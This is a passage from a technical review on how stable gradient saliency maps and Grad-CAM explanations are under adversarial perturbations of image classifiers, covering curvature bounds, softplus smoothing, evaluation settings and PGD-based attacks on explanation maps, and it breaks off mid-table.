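The bound grows very quickly with depth. If each layer has a norm of 3, the sum is 9 for one layer, 1,053 for three and 796,068 for six. A small bound would guarantee a stable map, but a huge one is almost no help in predicting how far the map will move. Ghorbani and colleagues sketch a similar bound and warn that such bounds are rarely tight in practice.

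With true ReLUs, β is infinite and the formula gives no limit. For that case, Dombrowski and colleagues derive a second bound, for paths along which the output stays constant. It limits the squared change in the gradient to the squared product of the layers' norms times the number of kinks on the path. This adds little, because a gradient is never longer than the product of the norms, so two gradients never differ by more than twice that product. The second bound is tighter only if the path crosses fewer than four kinks.

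### The surface of constant output

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) describes the same effect geometrically. All inputs that give a logit the same value form a surface, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker can move the input along the surface without changing the logit, and where the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes sharply too.

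In the max example, the contour for an output of 1.00 runs straight up to a corner at (1, 1) and then straight left. The clean input lies just below the corner and the perturbed input just to the left of it, so the directions perpendicular to the contour at these two inputs differ by 90 degrees.

The formal version compares gradients after rescaling them to length one, which gives a direction $n(x)$. For a softplus network and two nearby inputs on the same surface,

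$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\le\beta\,C\,d(x,x') .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, and a sharp corner has infinite curvature. The constant $C$ grows with the weights. It also grows as the gradient gets shorter, so the bound is weak where the logit is nearly flat. A folded surface can make the path between two inputs much longer than the straight line, so images that look almost identical may still be far apart along the surface.

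The factor β suggests a remedy, which is to compute the map with softplus in place of ReLU. In the max example, the first component of the gradient becomes $1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$:

| Activation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 1000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

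With β = 10, the second derivative is at most 2.5. The perturbation changes $x_1-x_2$ by 0.02, so the first derivative can change by at most 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, which matches the observed change from 0.525 to 0.475.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well for real networks. They replace the ReLUs only while computing the map, so the map describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the label. In the example with β = 10, the smoothed output is about 1.06 instead of 1.00, and the map divides the importance almost equally between the two pixels, although the true slope depends on only one. An equal division is arguably the better description of max(1.00, 0.99), but that has to be checked for each network. Max-pooling also keeps its kinks when only the ReLUs are replaced.

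SmoothGrad has a similar effect. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both pixels of (1.00, 0.99), the first pixel is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is roughly (0.53, 0.47). For a one-layer ReLU network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. For deeper networks, they report only that the softplus and SmoothGrad maps look alike. Both kinds of map were much more robust than plain gradient maps, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. Softplus needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

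In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues give some direct evidence that lower curvature makes gradient maps more stable. They trained softplus networks on CIFAR-10 with β values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, and otherwise the same settings. As β decreased, the Hessian norm, which measures curvature, fell from about 504 to 281, 59 and 39. After they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, the correlation between the old and new gradient maps rose from 0.34 to 0.39, 0.61 and 0.67 across the same networks. Accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 85.6%. The gain in stability was far from proportional to the drop in curvature, and random noise is a milder test than an attack.

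### The founding experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) introduced adversarial perturbations aimed at explanations. For ImageNet, they used 512 correctly classified images and a pretrained SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network. For CIFAR-10, they trained their own network with six convolutional layers, which reached 73% accuracy.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on the importance maps produced by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attack reduced the importance of the pixels that ranked highest on the clean image, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew importance to a chosen region. In one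 example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of pixel importance is in two maps. They also used the top-1000 intersection, the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that the maps have in common. Even random changes of +8 or −8 to every pixel reduced the average intersection to below 30% for all three methods. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more by both measures. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

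With a 30% overlap, the noisy maps still had a good deal in common with the clean ones, since two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image would share only about 2%. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, as Ghorbani and colleagues note, but the attacks moved it. The algorithm returned only perturbed images that kept their label, so the unchanged labels are not a separate finding, but the network's confidence did not change much either.

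The CIFAR-10 maps were more robust than the ImageNet maps, and Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images. In the one-layer model, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes $w\cdot x$ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the length of $w$ is fixed and its entries are of similar size, this sum grows with the square root of the number of values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε has seven times the effect on $w\cdot x$. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two networks also differed in design and accuracy.

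Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of explanations to the network rather than to the map methods, because a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the perturbation.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) went further by reproducing a chosen map while keeping all the class probabilities nearly constant. For each of six explanation methods, they perturbed 100 ImageNet images so that each image's map on VGG-16 resembled that of another, randomly chosen image. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The perturbed images closely resembled the originals, but the perturbations had no fixed budget, so the experiment does not show how many maps would fail at 8/255.

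### Why Grad-CAM is not exempt

Grad-CAM multiplies feature maps $A^k$ by weights $\alpha_k$, and a perturbation can change both. Before the final ReLU, the change in the map is

$$\sum_k\alpha'_kA'^k-\sum_k\alpha_kA^k=\sum_k\alpha_k\,(A'^k-A^k)+\sum_k(\alpha'_k-\alpha_k)\,A'^k ,$$

where the primes mark the perturbed input. The first sum is the effect of new feature maps under the old weights. The second is the effect of new weights, which are averaged gradients and can therefore jump when a later ReLU switches. VGG-16 has several dense layers with ReLUs between its last feature maps and the logits, so both sums can contribute. Averaging over its 14 × 14 cells cancels changes that vary at random from cell to cell, but an attacker can look for a perturbation whose effects add up.

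If a network has the final layers that CAM requires, the weights for a logit are constant, so the second sum is zero. If the method differentiates the probability instead of the logit, as in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), the weights again depend on the input through the softmax.

Constant weights do not guarantee a stable map either. The values of a class activation map add up to the logit, apart from a constant, but many different maps have the same total:

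$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both add up to 4, so the network would give the class the same score even though the strongest evidence moved from the upper left to the lower right. This only requires earlier layers that respond strongly to small changes in the pixels, so it can happen even when the score is a linear function of the feature maps.

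Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, conjecture that each explanation method captures only one aspect of a classifier's behaviour, so the label and the explanation map can change partly independently. The max function fits this description because neither its value nor its slope at a point determines the other.

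## Choosing which explanation map to compute

The terms "saliency map" and "Grad-CAM" don't specify the class, the score to differentiate, how to treat negative values, the layer or the scaling. Each of these settings can change how far the map seems to move under a perturbation.

### Which class to explain

A researcher can compute the perturbed copy's explanation map for the label predicted for the clean image, the label predicted for the perturbed copy, or the true label. If the perturbation changes the predicted label, this choice alone can produce or hide a change in the map.

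Suppose a network has the final layers that CAM requires and two final feature maps. The "cat" logit is the sum of the first map, which is active only in the upper left. The "dog" logit is the sum of the second, which is active only in the lower right. A perturbation lowers the first sum from 5.0 to 4.9 and raises the second from 4.9 to 5.0, so the predicted label of a cat photo changes from "cat" to "dog".

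| Class explained on the perturbed copy | Clean map | Perturbed map | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction, "cat" (also the true label) | 5.0 in the upper left | 4.9 in the upper left | almost none |
| New prediction, "dog" | 5.0 in the upper left | 5.0 in the lower right | complete |

The feature maps changed by only 2% in both rows, so the large change in the second row comes from explaining a different class. The "airliner" example of Selvaraju and colleagues, which shows maps for the dog and the cat, belongs to the first row.

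An attack can change the prediction without visibly changing the explanation map, even when the map explains the new prediction. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 and explained whichever label the network predicted. For every existing method they tried, the clean and attacked maps looked the same. They argue that the logits of different classes can depend on the same pixels, while the label depends on the difference between logits. They therefore rescaled the maps for two classes and subtracted one from the other. For a picture of a dog, the resulting map highlighted the head on the clean image, and the background and other body parts on the attacked copies.

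When an attack changes the predicted label, the most informative display has four maps, showing the original class and the new class on both the clean and the perturbed image. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) shows such a set for an image of a badger that the network classified as "computer" after an attack.

A test of explanation robustness only counts perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged, though that class can differ from the true label. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) recommends computing the map for the predicted label, because users often don't have the true label and because using it mixes the network's mistakes into the evaluation of the map. In one example, ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail. A map for "tiger shark" would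 not have explained the mistake.

Software that explains the highest-scoring class by default will switch classes without warning when the perturbation changes the predicted label. It is safer to save the class predicted for the clean input, request the map for that class on both the clean and perturbed inputs, and report changes in the predicted label separately.

### Logit or probability

The derivative of a softmax probability combines the derivatives of all the logits:

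$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A perturbation that does only this can therefore change the logit map without affecting the probabilities or their map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the extreme case by altering a network's weights in a way that distorts the Grad-CAM maps for logits but leaves those for probabilities unchanged.

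Probability maps have a different weakness. Their overall brightness depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the formula reduces to $P_c(1-P_c)$ times the difference between the two logit gradients. This factor is about 0.001 when $P_c$ is 0.999 and 0.09 when $P_c$ is 0.9, so a perturbation that lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 makes every value in the map about 90 times larger, even if the logit gradients don't change. Rescaling each map removes this effect. With more than two classes, the weights $P_k$ can also change the map's pattern, which rescaling does not undo.

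*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities because the training loss treats them as the network's intended output. However, in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM methods did better with probabilities, integration-based methods did better with logits, and plain gradient methods did not consistently do better with either. That benchmark measures fidelity, so it does not settle which score gives more stable maps. Either score is defensible in a robustness test, provided that the maps for both inputs use the same one.

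### Negative values

Suppose a perturbation changes the derivative at one pixel from 0.3 to −0.3. At that pixel, a signed map changes by 0.6, a map that keeps only positive values changes by 0.3, and a map of absolute values does not change.

For colour images, the researcher must also choose how to combine the channels' derivatives into one score per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 for red, green and blue scores 0.5. Adding the derivatives would give 0. SmoothGrad's result also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. If the derivative is 1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, averaging the signed values gives 0, while averaging the absolute values gives 1.

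Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which also hides changes. For example, a cell that goes from −0.4 to −0.1 is zero in both maps. If every cell is negative, the whole map is blank, so a test should count blank maps separately to avoid treating them as stable explanations.

### Layer and weighting rule

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the usual choice is the last one. But "the last layer" can be ambiguous. For a 224 × 224 image, VGG-16's last convolutional layer gives a 14 × 14 map, while using the output of the final max-pooling that follows it gives a 7 × 7 map.

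The rule for weighting the feature maps can even reverse a comparison between networks, as Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found with chest X-rays. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight based on higher-order gradients. The comparison covered 2,430 images that three convolutional networks all classified correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average overlap between the highlighted regions at the two stages:

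| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 has the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. The experiment tested stability under further training, so it does not show that the ranking would also depend on the kind of map when inputs are perturbed. It is still a good reason to test more than one kind of map before calling one network's explanations more stable than another's.

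### Normalisation

Researchers usually rescale maps before comparing them, often by dividing by the largest value. Take a map with four values, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose a perturbation doubles the first and leaves the others alone:

| | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 8, 2, 1, 0 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.125, 0 |
| Divided by the sum | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14, 0 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09, 0 |

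If only the largest value in a map doubles, dividing by the maximum makes that value look constant and the unchanged values look halved. Gu and Tresp prefer to divide by the sum because the largest gradient in an image is often an outlier.

Rescaling can also remove real information. Gu and Tresp examined Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps for two classes in the same photograph had almost the same nonzero pixels, but their average values differed by up to 80%, a difference that the usual rescaling for display hides.

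### Why an enlarged 7 × 7 map can look stable

Software enlarges a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map by interpolation to lay it over a 224 × 224 image. The result has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values, each covering a square of 32 × 32 pixels. If the evidence moves by ten pixels within one square, the map may hardly change, whereas the most important pixels in a gradient map could all change.

A coarse map also averages out noise. If a perturbation changes the 1,024 pixels in a square independently, with standard deviation $s$, their average changes with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{1024}=s/32$. Averaging any pixel map over blocks would stabilize it in the same way without making it describe the network any better. The comparison is fairer if the gradient map is also reduced to 7 × 7.

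*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports an adversarial sensitivity of 0.27 for the plain gradient and 0.09 for Grad-CAM on an ordinarily trained ResNet34. Guided Backpropagation has the lowest value, 0.05, but its maps highlight nearly the same pixels for different classes.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) gives an example of coarse maps with poor faithfulness. Jia, Zhao and Li removed pixels from images of semiconductor wafers in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's score fell, with lower results being better. Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on three networks, two of them convolutional. A method that estimates importance by masking random parts of the image scored about 0.1 on the same networks. These figures come from replacing pixels with zeros.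 Blurring the pixels instead reversed the ranking of the networks.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies involves a trade-off. More noise gives a steadier map, but one that says less about the image itself.

The average is also random. If the gradient at a pixel has standard deviation $s$ across noisy copies, the mean of $n$ copies has standard deviation $s/\sqrt n$. Two separate runs on the same clean image therefore differ by about $s\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.2$s$ with 50 copies and 0.05$s$ with 800. If a test draws new noise for the perturbed input, the change it measures includes this difference as well as the effect of the perturbation.

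A researcher can remove this sampling variation by fixing the random seed, so that both inputs get the same noise. But an attack may exploit the particular noise it was optimised against, so the researcher should also check the attacked image with fresh noise and repeat the whole comparison with several seeds. The distance between the maps from two runs with different seeds on the same clean image is a useful baseline, because smaller changes cannot be distinguished from sampling error.

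*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured sensitivity to such settings on 1,735 ImageNet images, using two ordinary convolutional networks and adversarially trained versions of both. As the number of SmoothGrad samples increased from zero to 800, the maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. On average, the similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Smoothing can therefore hide a difference between the networks that a study of adversarial training compares.

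Other methods are sensitive to their settings too. LIME, which hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and records how the prediction changes, often gave a different map when Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed. Another method slides a grey or black patch over the image and records the drop in the score. This method returned a blank map for a tennis ball 84 pixels wide when the patch was 29 pixels wide or smaller, because covering a small part of the ball barely affected the prediction.

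### Medical images under attack and corruption

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ten methods for computing these maps on the same chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. They ran the eight methods for convolutional networks on ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt. The other two methods were for transformers, a different type of network.

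Their attack was designed to lower the scores of the pixels that ranked highest on the clean image. It had a budget of 2/255 and up to 100 steps, and it accepted only perturbed images that kept their predicted label. Because the attack took a lot of computation, they ran it on 100 random images per method. They also applied reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to all the test images, without searching for a worst case as the attack did.

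The table shows the results for ResNet50 on skin lesions. Agreement compares where importance lies in the slightly smoothed maps, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps as images. Both equal 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Attack: agreement | Attack: SSIM | Low contrast: agreement | Low contrast: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Saliency | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
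| Input × gradient | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The three CAM methods were the most stable under reduced contrast, but under attack they had three of the four lowest agreement scores. Stability under ordinary image corruption is thus a poor predictor of stability under attack. The ranking under attack also depends on the measure, since Grad-CAM scores higher than the saliency map on SSIM but lower on agreement.

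Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks. It leads in most of their comparisons under attack, although the saliency map had higher agreement on chest X-rays for three of the four networks. SmoothGrad's scores are also suspiciously constant across perturbations. On ResNet50, its agreement was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the attack and all three corruptions, and its SSIM was 0.61 or 0.62. Much of the measured change may be SmoothGrad's sampling error. Comparing two runs on each clean image would measure that error.

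The saliency map's agreement may be good partly because the attack is weak. The attack follows the gradient of the map's values, and for a logit's saliency map this gradient is zero within each linear piece of a ReLU network. On ConvNeXt, which uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, the saliency map's agreement on skin lesions was only 0.49, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 on the other three networks.

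JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 0.91 to 0.77, so some of the changed maps explain a different label. Reduced contrast left accuracy at 0.90, which makes it the least confounded of the three corruptions for judging the maps.

### Class activation maps under noise

*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) compared six CAM methods on ResNet50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and one transformer. It applied several kinds of noise, blur and compression to 1,000 images from each of five datasets. It also used three standard adversarial attacks, but these were designed to change the predicted label, without regard to the map, so none of the results is a worst case for explanations.

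Each image was divided into segments, which were ranked by their average value in the map. Consistency is the typical overlap between the rankings for the clean and perturbed images when the label stays the same. Responsiveness measures how well the overlap predicts whether the label changed, where 0.5 is chance level. The final score is the product of consistency and responsiveness.

Grad-CAM++ scored highest on all three convolutional networks. For ResNet50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, it scored 0.419, compared with 0.374 for Grad-CAM and 0.215 for EigenCAM. EigenCAM takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class, so its maps hardly changed even when the label did.

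Multiplying consistency by responsiveness is meant to penalise such maps, but it does not do so reliably. A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so it would score 0.5, higher than any method in the main comparison. The formula also gives higher scores to maps that change with the label, although two labels may depend on the same evidence.

Some of the numbers Sarkar and colleagues published are also doubtful. In their results by noise level, the medium and high rows are identical for every type of noise, and the adversarial results are the same at all three strengths, although the budget rises from 0.01 to 0.1. These results deserve little weight, though Sarkar and colleagues agree with the Genoa study that Grad-CAM++ withstands ordinary noise better than Grad-CAM does.

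### Settings to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use explanation maps. It asks researchers to state:

1. the network, its training and the exact score explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling
3. the baseline image, if the method has one
4. how the method represents a missing feature, or which perturbations it uses
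5. the integration path or sampling scheme
6. which mathematical guarantees the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the resulting uncertainty
8. whether the map changes when the network's weights or the training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

Sarpong and Commey note that the sign Integrated Gradients gives to most features can differ between an all-zero baseline and an average baseline. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the input, it also changes when the input does, so a report of a robustness test should state whether the original and perturbed inputs share one baseline.

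The proposed checklist is for attribution studies in general. A robustness test needs a few more details, such as which class is explained on the perturbed copy and the size at which the maps are compared. The table gives two possible sets of choices for ResNet-50 that allow a fair comparison between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

| Setting | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Class, for both inputs | clean prediction | clean prediction |
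| Score | logit | logit |
| Layer | last convolutional block, 7 × 7 | input pixels, 224 × 224 |
| Negative values | cut after the weighted sum | average signed gradients, then take absolute values |
| Colour channels | none | largest of the three values |
| Size for comparison | 7 × 7, without enlargement | 7 × 7, by averaging 32 × 32 blocks |
| Normalisation | divide by the sum | divide by the sum |
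| Blank maps | count separately | count separately |
| Randomness | none | 50 samples, σ = 15% of the pixel range, ten seeds, same noise for both inputs |

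## Perturbing the inputs

A robustness test that uses a weak attack overstates robustness. A researcher therefore needs perturbations of different strengths, and evidence that the strongest one is effective.

### Random noise as a control

The simplest perturbation randomly adds or subtracts the full budget ε, separately for each colour value. Ghorbani and colleagues used it as the baseline for their attacks on explanation maps. This noise has the same Euclidean length as an attack that changes every value by ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is about 58% as long, so it is too small for a fair comparison.

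When the signs of a perturbation are random, their effects mostly cancel out. Suppose a logit has a derivative of size $g$ with respect to each of the 3,072 values in an image. An attacker who changes each value by $\varepsilon$, with the sign matching its derivative, changes the logit by about $3072\,\varepsilon g$. Random signs typically change it by $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon g\approx 55\,\varepsilon g$, which is 55 times less. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the ratio is 388. The same cancellation limits changes to the map, because each of its values also responds to a small perturbation roughly as a weighted sum of the input changes.

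Testing with noise shows how well a network handles disturbances that nobody has chosen, such as those from a camera sensor. It also shows how much of an attack's effect is due to the size of the perturbation alone. For that comparison, the researcher should try as many noise samples as the attack tries perturbed images. If the attack keeps the worst of 500 images, the researcher should keep the worst of 500 noise samples.

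However, stability under noise is poor evidence of stability in the worst case. Huang and colleagues typically estimate that one perturbation in 100 million changes the map. At that rate, 1,000 random draws have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a failure, even though a deliberate search on the same network found one.

### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to choose the signs:

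$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of each colour value's change times the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. If no value can change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes this change using only one forward and one backward pass, so it can find the easiest failures with little computation.

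FGSM's linear approximation of the loss can fail within the budget. Suppose the loss rises while a colour value increases by 0.01 and then falls at the same rate. FGSM changes the value by 0.031, past the peak, to a point where the loss is lower than on the clean image. A perturbation of 0.01 might have changed the label, but FGSM does not test it. A network can therefore withstand FGSM merely because its loss bends sharply near the image.

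The squared distance between the clean and perturbed explanation maps has its minimum, zero, at the clean image. Where this distance is smooth, its gradient there is also zero, so it gives no direction for a single step from the clean image. An attack on this distance therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed image and take several steps.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

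$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
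4. Clip each value to within ε of its clean value and to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

On a scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the first two gradients are positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. If the next gradient is negative, the value drops to 126. FGSM would have moved the original value to 112 or 128 in a single step.

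To test how thoroughly PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found many separate maxima, far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients of the loss will find much better maxima. This evidence covers attacks on the label, but an attack on the map has a different objective and may not converge as quickly.

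### Changing the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani and colleagues used the same kind of loop to attack explanation maps. Their attack takes 300 steps of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Each step increases a measure of the difference between maps, then clips the image to the budget. The attack doesn't use the label to choose steps, so much of a run may produce images that must be discarded because their label has changed.

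A more general method puts both outputs into the objective. Hahnemann and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{expl}}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the map. The attack minimises this sum, so each PGD step subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. With $D$ as the distance between the clean and perturbed maps, changing the two terms produces the different attacks:

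| Attack | Prediction loss falls as | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | a wrong label becomes more probable | none (γ = 0) |
| Explanation-preserving | a wrong label becomes more probable | $D$ |
| Prediction-preserving | the correct label becomes more probable | $-D$ |
| Dual | a wrong label becomes more probable | $-D$ |

If the attacker wants a particular picture as the map, the distance to that picture replaces $-D$.

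The best weights γ that Hahnemann and colleagues found for their attacks on undefended networks were between 0.967 and 0.992. Values this close to 1 make sense if the two losses have different scales. If the gradient of the prediction loss is 100 times as large as that of the explanation loss, γ = 0.99 roughly balances them, while an attack with γ = 0.5 would follow the prediction loss almost exclusively.

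In a prediction-preserving attack, the prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. The test requires only that the label stay the same, so the attack may use part of its perturbation budget to raise confidence unnecessarily. It is therefore worth trying several weights on the prediction loss and, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, keeping the most changed explanation map from the steps where the image kept its label.

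### Getting a gradient through ReLU

A gradient-based attack on a saliency map needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network, a logit's second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, so the gradient of the explanation loss is zero too. PGD then either leaves the input unchanged or follows only the prediction loss. The network looks robust because the maps hardly change, but the attack has not effectively searched for perturbations that would change them.

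Grad-CAM loses only part of its gradient. Its weights for a logit are constant between kinks, but its feature maps still vary with the pixels, so an attack can change them.

Dombrowski and colleagues solve the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus during the attack, then test the finished image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues also use softplus in their attack, and Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, likewise restore ReLU after tampering with a network's weights. The swap needs no retraining. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2020), it barely changes a network's outputs and maps, but only when the smoothing parameter β is large.

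A large β brings back the original difficulty, as the second derivative of softplus shows:

| β | At the kink | At a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 1000 | 250 | practically 0 |

With β = 10, the attack gets a useful gradient even at some distance from a kink, but the smoothed network may differ noticeably from the real one. Raising β to 1000 makes the two networks nearly agree, but the gradient then vanishes except right beside a kink. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore raise β from 10 to 100 during the attack, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. For DenseNet-121 they raised it from 30 to 300, because the smoothed maps did not resemble the ReLU maps at lower values.

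Zhang and colleagues smooth only the slope of the ReLU during the backward pass. On saliency maps, this worked much better than using the true slope. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) also smooths the slope, in attacks on explanation methods that include CAM and Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient of the prediction loss also vanished when the network assigned a probability of 1 to the attacker's label, which stalled the search. They fixed this by aiming for a probability slightly below 1.

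The perturbed image needs to be rechecked on the original network because the smoothed network is only a tool for finding the perturbation. If the image changes the softplus map but not the ReLU map, the attack has failed on the network under test. If this happens often, β was probably too small, and the attack should be rerun with a larger β. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) instead trained, attacked and explained softplus networks. Its results are valid for those networks but do not show how a ReLU network would behave.

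### Calibrating an attack on CIFAR-10

For each type of attack on both ResNet20's predictions and its Grad-CAM maps, Hahnemann and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of step size and γ on 2,000 test images, then ran the best combination on all 10,000. Reusing test images is harmless here because the aim is to find the worst case on those same images, though it would be a mistake when tuning a classifier.

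Hahnemann and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 5 to 500 in a dual attack with a square as the target map. Robust accuracy settled quickly, but the maps kept getting closer to the square for at least 200 steps. They therefore used 200 steps when training on such attacks and 500 for the final tests. The prediction-only attack in their training used seven steps.

The best step sizes for the map attacks were also small, from 0.0010 to 0.0019, compared with 0.0078 for the label attack. At 0.0010, a colour value needs 31 steps to move from its clean value to the edge of the budget. A researcher who combined this step size with the 10 or 20 steps of a typical label attack could not use the whole budget and would overestimate the stability of the maps.

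### How a poor objective flatters a network

The choice of prediction loss made an even larger difference, and not only when the target map was a square. The obvious way to change a label is to push the network away from the correct one by maximising the cross-entropy, $-\log P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Hahnemann and colleagues compared this with aiming at a random wrong label and at the most probable wrong label. The table gives robust accuracy and the average distance between clean and attacked maps on undefended networks:

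| Prediction objective | Explanation-preserving: accuracy | Explanation-preserving: map distance | Dual: accuracy | Dual: map distance |
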